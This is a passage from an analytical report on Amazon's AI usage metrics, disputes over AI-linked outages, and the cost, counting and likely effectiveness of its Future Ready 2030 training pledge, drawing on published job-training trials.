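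Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defended the thinking behind it. He said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and had become "5x to 10x more productive". This is one executive's estimate, and even if it is right, other engineers wouldn't necessarily become more productive by spending more. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an Axios report that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Anthropic's Claude in a month because it had set no limits on employees' use.

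### The guideline of 27 October 2026

Earlier versions of Amazon's guideline for software engineers avoided naming particular technologies, even as cloud computing and other changes reshaped the work over two decades. In a memo to engineers that Terkowitz introduced on the company's news site, Amazon's senior engineers wrote that they had "deeply debated" whether to make an exception for AI. They decided against it because any definition of good AI practice would probably look outdated within a year. The new version therefore focuses on engineers' impact on customers, the business and their teams.

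So the guideline kept the old approach of leaving technology out, when Amazon could easily have dropped that approach. It did not replace a rule requiring engineers to use a certain amount of AI.

However, the memo says that AI is certain to be at the centre of software engineering, and it urges anyone who hasn't started using it to do so as soon as possible. It also allows engineers to decide that AI doesn't help. Where current tools bring no benefit, it says, "that is a finding, not a failing", and the engineer should document the reasons and take them to a manager. This may be the most useful line in the memo for someone whose manager has complained about low usage.

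The authors would prefer to judge employees by long-term outcomes. They concede that outcomes can take a long time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends, so Amazon has sometimes counted token use, adoption of AI tools, code changes and reviews instead. They call these metrics flawed for being "disconnected from what matters", and warn that tokenmaxxing conflicts with frugality, one of Amazon's leadership principles.

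But Amazon is keeping the metrics. According to its October memo, they "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and should continue to do so for some time. The memo says it is appropriate for engineers to use them "with care and judgement" when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance. Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) points out that the memo does not say whether they count in formal reviews or promotions. In May the company had denied using them as performance metrics. The memo's career advice does not amount to a rating, but it is unlikely to have reassured engineers who doubted that denial.

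Amazon has not published the correlation, which could have several explanations. AI may make teams more productive. Strong teams may also adopt new tools sooner, and would have delivered more anyway. And if "outputs" includes code changes, part of the correlation is almost automatic, since people who have AI write more code will usually submit more of it. Only the first explanation would give Amazon a reason to push a low-usage team to use AI more.

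The authors also advise managers to find out why people at the 10th percentile of AI adoption are not using AI effectively, and to check whether heavy use at the 90th is producing matching gains in delivery. This is a sensible use of a flawed number, because managers investigate before drawing conclusions. A manager following this advice would ask Ben why his bug took 5 million tokens. The manager might also ask Ana why she uses so few, and would need to accept that she is simply efficient.

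Human Resources Director reported that the 80% weekly target was still in place in late October. Amazon has also adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. It should be harder to inflate than a token count, because idle agents don't produce useful code. How much harder depends largely on who decides what is useful. If any code that goes live qualifies, an engineer can raise the figure by splitting one change into five.

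Galetti's post came out less than three months after Amazon closed the leaderboard and nine weeks before the memo. She cited 100,000 lines of code in her headline. According to the memo, measuring lines of code is at odds with another leadership principle, "invent and simplify". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has also used its developer blog to criticise companies for chasing "simplified metrics like lines of code".

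The comparison is a little unfair, since the guideline covers software engineers and nobody has suggested that Amazon rewarded its HR chief for lines of code. But her post also described an app that cut a four-hour check to one second, which is the kind of result the memo favors. By the memo's standard, the app would have made a better headline, provided she could document the time saved.

### The employees' open letter

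In November 2025, the staff campaign group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published its *AI Open Letter*, which asks Jassy and his senior leadership team for a more responsible rollout of AI. More than 1,000 Amazon employees and more than 4,000 outside supporters have signed it. The letter predates the reports of tokenmaxxing by about six months, so the complaint about pressure did not begin with the leaderboard.

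The signatories write that Amazon is "forcing us to use AI" and preparing for a future in which it can discard them more easily. They say the company expects more output on shorter timelines, imposes "mandates to build AI tools for wasteful use cases" and invests little in career advancement. On job losses, they cite Jassy's statement that he expects to employ fewer people. They devote much of the letter to other subjects, accusing Amazon of abandoning its climate goals to build data centres and objecting to the use of its technology for surveillance, deportation and weapons.

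In a later statement about the leaderboard, Amazon said it does not require teams to use AI, which contradicts the word "forcing". The two sides may mean different things by that word. A company can have no rule requiring any individual to use AI and still set a target that makes managers pressure people who don't.

The letter is good evidence that a substantial group of employees felt this way, but not that most did. Its thousand signers were about 0.3% of the 350,000 office staff Amazon had before the cuts, and they chose to sign a letter from a group that campaigns on climate. But signing a public criticism of an employer is risky, so more employees almost certainly agreed with the letter than signed it.

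The signatories rely on press reports from May 2025 for the claim about workload. TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* describes engineers who spent less time brainstorming and more time checking AI-generated code, which left some feeling like bystanders in their own jobs. Jassy had emphasised the benefits, telling shareholders that Amazon's AI assistant had cut the average time to upgrade an application from 50 developer days to a few hours. These accounts are compatible, because AI can remove one tedious job and create another, and a team that saves time on upgrades may get a shorter deadline for its next project.

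Evidence from other companies gives the workload claim some support. ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, analysed 164,000 workers. After they adopted AI tools, their time on email, messaging and chat more than doubled, and their uninterrupted, focused work fell by 9%, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Comparing the same people before and after cannot show that AI caused these changes, since something else may have changed at the same time. More messages also do not necessarily mean more work.

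### AI-assisted changes and outages

Two sets of reports in early 2026 linked AI tools to failures in Amazon's systems, and Amazon publicly disputed both. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported in February that the company's AI coding tools had caused at least two AWS outages. Engadget reported that one of them lasted 13 hours.

Amazon replied that there had been only one event, in December 2025. It affected a single service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and the company received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, a role with misconfigured access, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It then required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

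Amazon is right that a person with too much access can also do damage, but such access is probably more dangerous when an AI agent has it, because an agent working through a task may do something drastic where a person might hesitate.

The second dispute concerned the four retail incidents in March. That month, the Financial Times reported that someone had removed a reference to AI from an internal document. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". The note also mentioned new uses of AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

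Amazon answered that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Only one involved an AI tool, and in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company still described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own controls.

That understates the role of the AI tool, whose bad advice helped cause the mistake. Weak controls may explain why the mistake spread so far. The engineer could also have been misled by reading the old wiki page directly, but would at least have had a chance to notice when it was last updated.

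If Amazon's statement is true, AI-written code did not repeatedly break the website, as the most alarming version of the story has it. Neither side has connected the incidents to the usage target, and the reports came two months before the MeshClaw tokenmaxxing. They do show another weakness of counting AI use, since wrong advice uses tokens just as right advice does.

The review rules that followed are also in dispute. According to Fortune (2026), Treadwell told staff that more senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" that required engineers to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them to 335 critical systems that directly affect shoppers.

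Both accounts could be accurate if the reset applied to every change to those systems, whether a person or AI wrote it. Amazon would then have tightened its rules without adding any specifically for AI. In a note obtained by CNBC, Treadwell called the approach "controlled friction". It slowed engineers down on the systems where a mistake would do the most harm, while Amazon was also measuring how much they used AI to work faster.

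## The $2.5 billion training pledge

Amazon's Future Ready 2030 pledge comes to $50 for each of the 50 million people it has promised to help prepare for the future of work. About 1% of them, the employees in its tuition programme Career Choice, are due to get 40% of the money. Most of the others will probably get free online courses of a kind Amazon already offered. After a year, Amazon had not reported how much it had spent or how many people it had reached. It beat the targets of its earlier pledges, but mostly by counting people who took part in training, whether or not they finished or found a better job.

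### What the money pays for

Amazon says it has more than 20 training programmes for students, employees and job seekers. Galetti named six of them when she announced the pledge in October 2025, and Amazon has since given a budget for only one, Career Choice.

| Programme | What it offers | Who can use it | Open after a layoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career Choice | Prepaid tuition for degrees, certificates, school diplomas and language classes | Eligible Amazon employees | No new funding |
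| Amazon Future Engineer | Computer science and robotics lessons, some scholarships | School students | No |
| AWS Educate | Free introductory courses on cloud computing and AI | Anyone | Yes |
| AWS Skill Builder | More than 900 free courses, plus a paid premium version | Anyone | Yes, the free courses |
| Machine Learning University | Courses on building AI systems | Employees with a technical background; anyone can take the public version | Yes, the public version |
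| Mechatronics and Robotics Apprenticeship | Paid classroom and on-the-job training for technicians | Apprentices on Amazon's payroll | Only if Amazon hires them again |

Amazon says Career Choice covers tuition for associate and bachelor's degrees, industry certificates such as commercial driving licences, and basic courses in English or for a high school diploma. The company pays the college in advance, so warehouse workers don't have to pay first and claim the money back. UNC Charlotte's *Amazon Career Choice Program* gives the yearly limit as $5,250 for full-time employees and $2,625 for part-time ones.

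The rules have changed over time and differ between countries. Hourly employees in the US once had to wait 90 days to apply, but by autumn 2026 Amazon described the benefit as available to eligible employees from their first day. In Germany, the programme was open to permanent employees in the three lowest job levels after a year's service, with a limit of €4,500 a year, according to heise online's *Amazon invests one billion US dollars in training program*.

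Amazon also benefits from the training. *300 colleges, 400 courses, and a $1.2 billion investment* (Confino, 2023) reported that truck driving was the most popular course and that the programme mainly prepared people for work Amazon needed done. In June 2026, John Boumphrey, who runs Amazon in the UK, gave much the same reason for the $1 billion, according to Amazon: "We couldn't find enough skilled people for the roles we need." This can still be good for employees, since training tied to real vacancies is more likely to be useful. They are also free to leave without repaying the tuition, and some train for healthcare jobs that Amazon does not offer.

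The AWS courses also serve Amazon's interests, because AWS Educate teaches cloud computing on Amazon's products, which learners may later choose or recommend at work.

### What a laid-off employee can use

Career Choice is the part of the pledge that would probably help a laid-off employee most, but Amazon funds only current employees in eligible roles. Someone laid off halfway through a prepaid course can presumably finish it, because Amazon does not ask for the money back. They would have to pay for any later courses themselves.

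The timing was also unlucky for US office staff, who could not use Career Choice until January 2026. The first people cut in the October round left on 26 January, so they had less than four weeks to enrol, if Amazon let people under notice enrol at all. Those cut in January had about three months.

In October 2026, Amazon opened enrolment in professional credentials for US employees who already have a bachelor's degree and want to change careers, such as a recruiter who wants to become a teacher. The fields include clean energy, cybersecurity, semiconductors, teaching and nursing. Most of the courses take 18 months or less, and employees may have to pay part of the cost. Of all the training Amazon offered, these courses might have best suited the recruiters who lost their jobs in the two large rounds, but those recruiters had left before enrolment opened.

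The remaining option is the free online courses, which might help a marketing manager who is curious about cloud computing but offer much less to an engineer who spent ten years building it. Former employees can still study for AWS certificates on Skill Builder, but the free yearly AI exam is for current staff.

AWS re/Start, which Galetti did not mention in the announcement, may be a better fit for some. Amazon describes it as a free course with more than 400 hours of teaching. One track is for unemployed or underemployed people with little or no technical experience, and another is for people who have worked in other areas of IT. Amazon says the course connects more than 98% of its graduates with interview opportunities. That is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many graduates were hired, and it leaves out everyone who dropped out.

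None of these programmes is specifically for people Amazon has laid off. Amazon's direct help for them was the severance package and 90 days to look for another role inside the company.

### Fifty dollars a person

The average of $50 hides a large difference between employees in Career Choice and everyone else:

| Group | People | Money | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career Choice | 500,000 | $1 billion | $2,000 |
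| Everyone else | 49.5 million | $1.5 billion | about $30 |
| Whole pledge | 50 million | $2.5 billion | $50 |

This assumes that the 500,000 employees count towards the 50 million. The $1 billion is part of the $2.5 billion, although Amazon later called it "an additional $1 billion".

An average of $2,000 is 38% of the $5,250 annual limit for a full-time US employee. If all 500,000 employees used the full limit once, it would cost $2.6 billion, more than the entire pledge. Most must therefore take short or cheap courses, or study for only part of a year. Suppose 10 out of every 100 participants work towards a degree and use the full limit for three years. They would use $157,500 of the $200,000 available for the group, leaving about $470 for each of the other 90. That could pay for a language class or a short certificate, but not much college.

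The $30 for everyone else buys even less. For most of these people, Amazon could not pay for a basic AWS certification exam, which AWS values at $100, or a year of the premium version of Skill Builder, which it values at $449. Some people will receive far more than $30. In the first year, Amazon Future Engineer awarded 200 scholarships worth up to $40,000 each, according to Newsroom America, and one full scholarship uses up the average share of about 1,300 other people.

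The budget is too small for much individual teaching. If an instructor costs $40 an hour, $30 pays for 45 minutes. So most of the 50 million will almost certainly get something that costs little per extra person, such as a recorded course or a lesson plan.

Training can be useful even when it costs little per person. A course that costs $300,000 to produce and reaches 100,000 people costs $3 per person, and a motivated learner might get a great deal from it. But free courses mostly help people who have the time and confidence to study alone and know which course to pick. Someone who has just lost a job may need advice or income more than a course.

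As part of a White House initiative on AI education, Amazon has also promised to support AI training for 4 million US learners by 2028, with up to $30 million in credits for its cloud services. That is at most $7.50 in credits per learner, even less than under the $2.5 billion pledge. Amazon presumably counts at least some of these learners towards the 50 million, but it has not said so.

It is also unclear how much of the $2.5 billion is cash. In August 2026, Amazon announced a separate offer for university students, which it valued at more than $500 million. Each student can receive up to $579 in benefits: $449 for a year of premium Skill Builder, $100 for an exam and $30 in cloud credits. These are all Amazon products valued at Amazon's prices, and providing one more Skill Builder subscription costs the company far less than $449. At the full $579 each, $500 million would cover about 860,000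 students.

Amazon has not described the student offer as part of Future Ready 2030, but if it values any of the pledge in the same way, its real spending will be below $50 a person. Career Choice tuition is different because most of that money has to go to outside colleges.

### Microsoft's larger pledge

In July 2025, three months before Amazon's announcement, Microsoft (2025) promised to donate more than $4 billion in cash and technology over five years to schools, community and technical colleges, and nonprofits. It also set a goal of helping 20 million people earn a credential in AI skills within two years.

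Microsoft's $4 billion covers five years, but its goal of 20 million people covers only two. Dividing one by the other gives $200 a person, four times Amazon's figure, which overstates the difference. Microsoft's goal works out at 10 million people a year, roughly the pace Amazon needs to reach 50 million by 2030. If Microsoft kept that up for five years, it would reach 50 million people at $80 each.

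Even $80 is a rough comparison. Microsoft's donations go to institutions, which may use them for things other than AI credentials, and the credentials may have their own budget. Part of the $4 billion is technology, which Microsoft may value at list price. Still, the comparison suggests that Amazon's $50 is low for a pledge of this kind, but not absurdly low.

Microsoft's goal is easier to check because a person either has a credential or does not, while Amazon has promised only to "help prepare" people. However, Microsoft includes everything from "foundational fluency" to advanced technical training, so some credentials may take only a few hours.

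Microsoft's timing was no better than Amazon's. It announced its pledge a week after a round of job cuts, according to the headline of The Spokesman-Review's *A week after layoffs linked to AI cost, Microsoft pledges $4B*.

### What counts as preparing someone

Rijo summarised the pledge as preparing 50 million people for "AI work". Amazon's own phrase, "the future of work", is broader and even harder to measure. A person could count as prepared after enrolling in a course, finishing it, earning a credential or getting a job.

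The choice makes an enormous difference. In this invented example, Amazon spends $30,000 on a free course that 1,000 people start:

| What Amazon counts | People | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Started the course | 1,000 | $30 |
| Finished it | 300 | $100 |
| Passed an exam | 50 | $600 |
| Got a job because of it | 10 | $3,000 |

The course and the money are the same in every row, but a company that counts enrolments can report 100 times as many people as one that counts jobs. The last row is also much harder to measure, because some of the ten people might have found a job without the course.

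Galetti has suggested that the pledge is meant to lead to jobs, writing on Amazon's news site in August that it "connects education directly to real employment outcomes". But Amazon has not published a definition of "prepare" or a count of those outcomes.

Its figures for Career Choice show why a definition matters. In the October 2025 announcement, Amazon said the programme had helped more than 250,000 employees "jump into new careers", 100,000 of them in the past year. A few months earlier, it had given the same two numbers for employees who had merely participated. The wording has moved back and forth since:

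| Date | Employees since 2012 | Amazon's description |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | More than 50,000 | Received training |
| By 2023 | More than 130,000 | Received training |
| Mid-2025 | More than 250,000 | Participated |
| October 2025 | More than 250,000 | Moved into new careers |
| June 2026, on its European site | More than 300,000 | Participated |
| June 2026, in a post about a jobs coalition | More than 300,000 | Earned degrees and certificates and moved into new careers |
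| Autumn 2026 | More than 300,000 | Participated |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 | Participated |

The October 2025 claim is almost certainly wrong as written. 250,000 could be both the number who took part and the number who changed careers only if every participant had finished and then found different work. Many were still studying, and others had taken courses that do not lead directly to a new career, such as the English classes that more than 25,000 US employees had joined.

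Amazon told Confino that 80% of participants worldwide completed its certificate-level courses in 2022, and that 75% completed its basic courses in the US. These are good rates, but even if 80% applied to the whole programme, at most 200,000 of the 250,000 would have finished, and fewer would have moved to a new job as a result.

GeekWire repeated the stronger version of the claim when it covered the jobs coalition in June 2026. It reported that Career Choice had helped more than 300,000 employees earn degrees and certificates, which Amazon had said the same day.

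The November 2026 figure of 500,000 is also hard to explain. It would mean that about 200,000 employees joined within a few months, when Amazon had previously reported about 100,000 in a whole year. The opening to office staff in January and the expansion to Japan and Mexico in August would have added some, but probably not 200,000 so quickly. Amazon may have changed how it counts, or the figure could be a mix-up with the goal of training *another* 500,000 employees. If the figure were correct and comparable with the earlier ones, Amazon would already be 40% of the way to that goal and would surely have mentioned it.

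The apparent doubling from 250,000 in October 2025 to 500,000 a year later is therefore poor evidence that the programme is growing quickly, and no evidence that twice as many people have found new careers.

Amazon could clear this up. In 2023 it told Confino that it tracks course completion and job placement. It declined to give an overall completion rate, saying the programme had changed too much to compare years fairly, and it did not answer questions about job placement. Galetti told Confino that a team of economists helps Amazon evaluate its programmes. That team presumably knows how many participants changed jobs.

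### The earlier pledges

Amazon has made promises like this before, and it reports having exceeded them. In 2019, it committed $700 million to train 100,000 US employees by 2025. It increased that commitment in September 2021, and *Our Upskilling Commitments* lists it as $1.2 billion for 300,000 US employees. In December 2020, Amazon also promised free cloud training for 29 million people by 2025, at a cost of "hundreds of millions of dollars".

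| Pledge | Money | Target | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, 2019 | $700 million | 100,000 in the US | $7,000 |
| Employees, 2021 | $1.2 billion | 300,000 in the US | $4,000 |
| Cloud learners, 2020 | "Hundreds of millions" | 29 million worldwide | about $7 to $31 |
| Career Choice, 2026 | $1 billion | 500,000 worldwide | $2,000 |

The range for cloud learners takes "hundreds of millions" to mean between $200 million and $900 million.

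Amazon has pledged less money per employee with each new pledge. The training is not necessarily worse, since courses may be cheaper or employees may be in countries where education costs less. The earlier pledges also covered several programmes, while the $1 billion is for Career Choice alone.

Galetti reported in October 2025 that Amazon had helped more than 700,000 employees gain new skills, "exceeding our target by more than seven times over". This compares a worldwide total with the original US target of 100,000, which Amazon had since raised to 300,000. The US total was 425,000, about 1.4 times the later target.

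Amazon's page about the pledge describes the 425,000 people as having "participated in a skills training program since 2019". Amazon (2021) used the same measure when it reported 70,000 participants two years into the effort. In the first year, the company had counted the 15,000 employees who had enrolled. Amazon does not state in any of these descriptions that people had to finish a programme to be counted.

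There is little evidence on spending. Amazon declined to tell Confino in 2023 how much of the $1.2 billion it had spent. It later said it had invested more than $1.2 billion in more than 350,000 US employees, or about $3,400 each, but it has not published a breakdown by year or programme.

Amazon reports 31 million cloud learners in 200 countries and territories, against a target of 29 million. It passed the target in July 2024, more than a year early, according to Chain Store Age. The company has not explained what a person must do to count as a learner, so someone who watches the first ten minutes of a long course may count the same as someone who finishes it. Amazon may also count people twice if they use both AWS Educate and Skill Builder, particularly since AWS Educate does not require an Amazon or AWS account.

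Amazon has published a few firmer results. More than 8,000 US employees have earned a GED, the equivalent of a high school diploma, and more than 2,000 have earned the diploma itself. These credentials are often valuable to the people who earn them, but the two groups together make up about 4% of the 250,000 people who had taken part in Career Choice at the time.

The best pay figures come from the Mechatronics and Robotics Apprenticeship. Participants get a rise of nearly 23% after the classroom stage and another 26% after on-the-job training, or about 55% in total. That roughly matches Galetti's claim that graduates can earn up to 58% more than typical entry-level starting pay. Amazon also put the gain at up to $21,500 a year "on average", which is confusing because "up to" describes a maximum, not an average.

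The pay rise is probably real, because a robotics technician does more skilled work than someone packing boxes. But Amazon does not report how many apprentices start, how many finish or how it chooses them, and some might have been promoted anyway. The programme is also small compared with the pledge. Amazon mentions on its European site more than 6,000 apprenticeships of all kinds since 2013, about one for every 8,000 people it has now promised to reach.

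### How much of the pledge is new

Amazon could get most of the way to its new targets by continuing what it was already doing. It took about three and a half years to reach 29 million cloud learners, or roughly 8 million a year. Five more years at that pace would add about 40 million people, four-fifths of the 50 million target.

The same is true of Career Choice, which had about 100,000 participants in 2024 and, by Amazon's count, another 100,000 in 2025. At that rate, the programme would attract about 450,000 between June 2026 and the end of 2030. Reaching the goal of another 500,000 would take only a slightly higher rate, and the programme has since opened to many more people. Some of each year's participants may be returning students, which would make the goal harder to reach.

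The pledge may still be worth making. Keeping a large tuition programme going for five years is expensive, and a company looking for savings could have cut it. The expansion to office staff and the new professional credentials are also real additions. But the headline figures make the change look bigger than it probably is, especially to readers who don't know about the earlier pledges.

Amazon has also not said whether it started counting from zero in October 2025. If it included the 31 million earlier learners, it started more than 60% of the way to its target.

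### The first year

Galetti's November 2026 update covers the new credentials and the $1 billion for Career Choice. It also reports that Amazon Future Engineer had given 1.1 million students more than 17 million hours of free computer science and robotics lessons. That is about 15 hours per student, enough for an introduction.

The student total may not be an increase. Chain Store Age had earlier reported that the same programme reached more than 2 million students in a year, also with more than 17 million hours. That count included courses in literacy and careers, so the two totals may not be comparable.

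The update, as Newsroom America summarised it, omits how much of the $2.5 billion Amazon has spent and how many of the 50 million people it has reached, which are the two most important figures. At an even pace, Amazon would have spent nearly $500 million and reached nearly 10 million people. The 1.1 million students would make up about 11% of those people. The summarised update also omits how many people finished their courses, earned a credential or found work.

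The $1 billion is a commitment, so it does not fill the gap. One of the few actual budgets is for Europe, where Amazon said it was investing more than €30 million in Career Choice in 2026. Spread evenly from June 2026 to the end of 2030, the $1 billion would come to about $220 million a year worldwide, so Europe's share would be around 15%. That share seems reasonable for a company with most of its workforce in the US, but it shows little about spending elsewhere.

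One year is early to judge a five-year programme by its results. Employees who started a degree in January 2026, for example, could hardly have finished it by November. But Amazon already knows how much it has spent, and it must have some count of participants if it is eventually to claim that it has reached 50 million.

### Robots, layoffs and the timing

Amazon made the pledge between two pieces of bad news for workers. Earlier that week, the New York Times had reported on internal documents about warehouse automation. Five days after the pledge, Amazon announced the first large round of office job cuts.

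According to those documents, Amazon's automation team expected robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the US by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025) reported that this was part of a larger plan to automate 75% of operations. By 2033, Amazon could avoid filling as many as 600,000 jobs. That is about half its US workforce, which had more than tripled since 2018 to almost 1.2 million, according to the Times report reproduced in Picciano's *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*.

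The documents concerned people Amazon would otherwise have hired as it grew. They did not explicitly call for laying off current warehouse staff, although some headlines referred to replacing 600,000 people. Amazon said the documents were incomplete and misleading, and seemed to reflect one team's views rather than its overall hiring strategy.

The day after the pledge, Allwork.Space's *Amazon Launches $2.5B Future Ready 2030 Program To Upskill 50 Million People* (2025) called the announcement "consistent with a strategy to manage public concern" about jobs lost to technology. It also noted that Amazon had reportedly discussed avoiding words such as "automation" and calling its robots "cobots", short for collaborative robots. According to People Matters' *Amazon plans to deploy robots to automate 600,000 human roles*, the documents also included a plan to present Amazon as a "good corporate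 citizen" through community engagement.

This last detail is the critics' best argument, because it suggests that at least some people at Amazon wanted to use good works to soften the reaction to automation. But the published accounts do not connect that plan to Future Ready 2030, and Amazon could believe in the programme and also want good publicity from it.

Amazon can reply that it has paid for employees' education since 2012, long before generative AI or these layoffs. Its earlier pledges ran until 2025, so a new one was due around then regardless of the news. It also pays for courses that help employees leave the company, which suggests that publicity is not its only aim. No public evidence shows that Amazon timed the pledge to soften the news of the cuts.

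Amazon's automation plans could also limit who benefits from the pledge. Career Choice is open only to employees, so people Amazon doesn't hire because robots do the work can't get the $2,000. They can still use the free courses, but spending on those is about $30 a person. If the team's forecast is right, the programme would help current warehouse workers most, including some who train to maintain the robots, and do very little for people who might have been hired after them.

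### RAISE US and a stricter measure

On 25 June 2026, Amazon became a founding member of RAISE US, the group behind the November report on missing white-collar jobs. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, runs the group, which she launched with Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana. It wants to help workers through the changes AI brings by testing new kinds of training, support between jobs, and incentives for employers to retrain staff instead of laying them off. Its first partnerships are in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, so the pilots do not yet cover Washington state, where Amazon made thousands of its cuts.

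RAISE US aims to raise $1 billion over several years and had secured more than half at launch, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). Amazon is one of four anchor partners, along with Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. In its announcement, Amazon did not disclose how much it is contributing or whether the money comes out of the $2.5 billion.

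The group asks employers to publicly support helping workers through the transition and to help design pilots. Members could do both and still cut jobs. But some of the pilots will test ways to move employees into new roles within the same company, which is close to what many of Amazon's office staff needed in October 2025. The part of RAISE US that develops and tests policy takes no corporate money, to protect its independence.

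Jassy welcomed RAISE US as a way to apply Amazon's experience with Career Choice "at a national scale". But the group plans to judge its success by whether workers "land and keep good jobs", a stricter measure than Amazon has used for its own programmes. It also wants public money for training to reward employment instead of enrolment.

Amazon could apply the same measure to Future Ready 2030. For Career Choice, it would need to report how many people started each type of course, how many finished, and what they were doing and earning a year later, including those who had left the company. Tracking this would be difficult for millions of anonymous online learners, but much easier for employees, whose jobs and pay are already in Amazon's records. Galetti's HR organisation runs the programme and, she said in 2023, has economists studying its effects.

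## Whether job training leads to jobs

Some job training raises pay for years, but some appears to have little effect. The best results in randomised trials come from programmes that select their applicants, train them for a particular industry and work closely with employers. These programmes cost between about $4,500 and $23,000 a person, compared with an average of $2,000 for Career Choice and $30 for everyone else in Amazon's pledge. There is much less evidence about free online courses, which most of the 50 million people will probably get. Amazon's participant counts can't show whether its training leads to jobs, because they don't show what would have happened to the same people without it.

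### Why a comparison group matters

In this invented example, 2,000 laid-off workers apply for a course with 1,000 places, and the organisers draw lots. A year later, 700 of the 1,000 who got a place have jobs, but so do 650 of the 1,000 who missed out. Among another 1,000 laid-off workers who never applied, 500 have jobs. If the course cost $2,000 a person, its apparent success depends on the comparison:

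| Compared with | Jobs apparently due to the course | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 700 | about $2,900 |
| People who never applied | 200 | $10,000 |
| Applicants who missed out in the draw | 50 | $40,000 |

Only the last row is a fair estimate. People who apply for a course tend to be more determined than those who don't, so more of them would have found work anyway. Drawing lots spreads the determined people roughly evenly between the two groups. Even with 1,000 people in each group, though, luck affects the result enough that the true number of extra jobs could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 90.

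Comparing people's pay before and after a course is also misleading. Many start training just after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low, and their pay would have partly recovered without it. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, give this as a possible reason for the wage gains among people who used US federal job programmes. They also note that 70% of recent participants had jobs within a year of leaving, but without a comparison group, this figure cannot show how many of them the programmes helped.

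RAISE US plans to use a stricter measure, whether people find and keep good jobs, but even that would need a comparison with similar people who didn't get the training. Amazon could create such a comparison group cheaply by drawing lots whenever a course has more applicants than places. Where nobody has drawn lots, researchers look for a natural experiment, in which something close to chance decided who got the training.

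### General federal training

Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports the main US trial of general job training. Between November 2011 and April 2013, researchers randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to three levels of help. The first group could get everything the federal programmes offered, including funding for training. The second could get help from staff but no training money for 15 months. The third could use only the basic services open to everyone. Training funding usually comes as a voucher. Jacobs and Canedy's figures of $500 million a year for about 200,000 people average $2,500 per person.

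Access to funded training did not measurably raise earnings over 30 months. But this was a weak test, because 50% of the people with access enrolled in a course, compared with 41% of those without it, who paid for themselves or found other funding. If training raised pay by $3,000 a year for each of the nine extra trainees per 100 people, the group's average would rise by only $270, which is hard to detect when pay varies so much from person to person. Mathematica calls its evidence on training inconclusive.

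The trial shows that a programme can have a good completion rate without a detectable effect on pay, so completion rates alone are not reliable evidence that training works. About 78% of the people with access who enrolled in a course finished one, close to the 80% that Amazon reported for its certificate courses in 2022. Only 41% of those who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it.

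Help from staff did better. The second group earned about $7,100 (20%) more than the third over 30 months, according to surveys, or $3,300 (7%) more over 36 months, according to official records. On average, its members received only 27 more minutes of one-on-one help, but they also attended more workshops, took more skills assessments and got more help with expenses such as childcare.

### Training for a named industry

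Stronger results come from programmes that prepare people for jobs in one industry, such as IT or health care. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants, mostly people on low incomes without degrees. Three of the evaluations followed people for at least five years:

| Programme | People in the trial | Cost per person | Latest gain in yearly earnings |
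|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance: four providers in several industries | More than 2,500 | $4,459 to $7,527 | 12%, after six years |
| Project Quest: one to three years of college, mainly for health care jobs | Fewer than 400 | About $10,500, plus college costs | 15%, after eleven years |
| Year Up: six months of classes and a six-month internship | More than 2,500 | $23,135 | 34%, after five years |

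The WorkAdvance and Year Up costs are the programmes' spending minus the cost of the help the comparison group received. The fourth evaluation, of three older programmes, found a 29% gain in the second year.

Most of the lasting gain came from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment. Eighteen months after the lottery, 46% of the Year Up group had jobs paying at least $15 an hour, compared with 15% of the control group.

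The provider made a large difference. Per Scholas, which trains people in New York for IT jobs, had the lowest cost in WorkAdvance and raised participants' earnings by $28,661 over five years. St. Nick's Alliance, in the same city, had the highest cost and little effect on earnings. Per Scholas had much more experience with this kind of training and had already produced a large gain in the older evaluation.

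These programmes screened applicants before the draw. Depending on the provider, applicants had to attend interviews, pass a drug test, and have a high school diploma or meet a minimum level in reading and maths. Screening does not explain the gains, because both groups had passed it. But it limits whom the results apply to, and a programme that accepted everyone might do worse.

Katz and colleagues suggest that outside programmes can produce large gains by providing training that employers don't. An employer that teaches widely useful skills may lose its trained staff to a rival, so employers tend to provide too little of this training. On this view, one of the better features of Career Choice is that Amazon is willing to pay for courses that help people leave.

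### Retraining people who lost jobs to trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance was a US programme for people who had lost jobs because of imports. Like Amazon's laid-off office staff, its participants had lost established jobs. Studies of the programme have produced sharply conflicting results.

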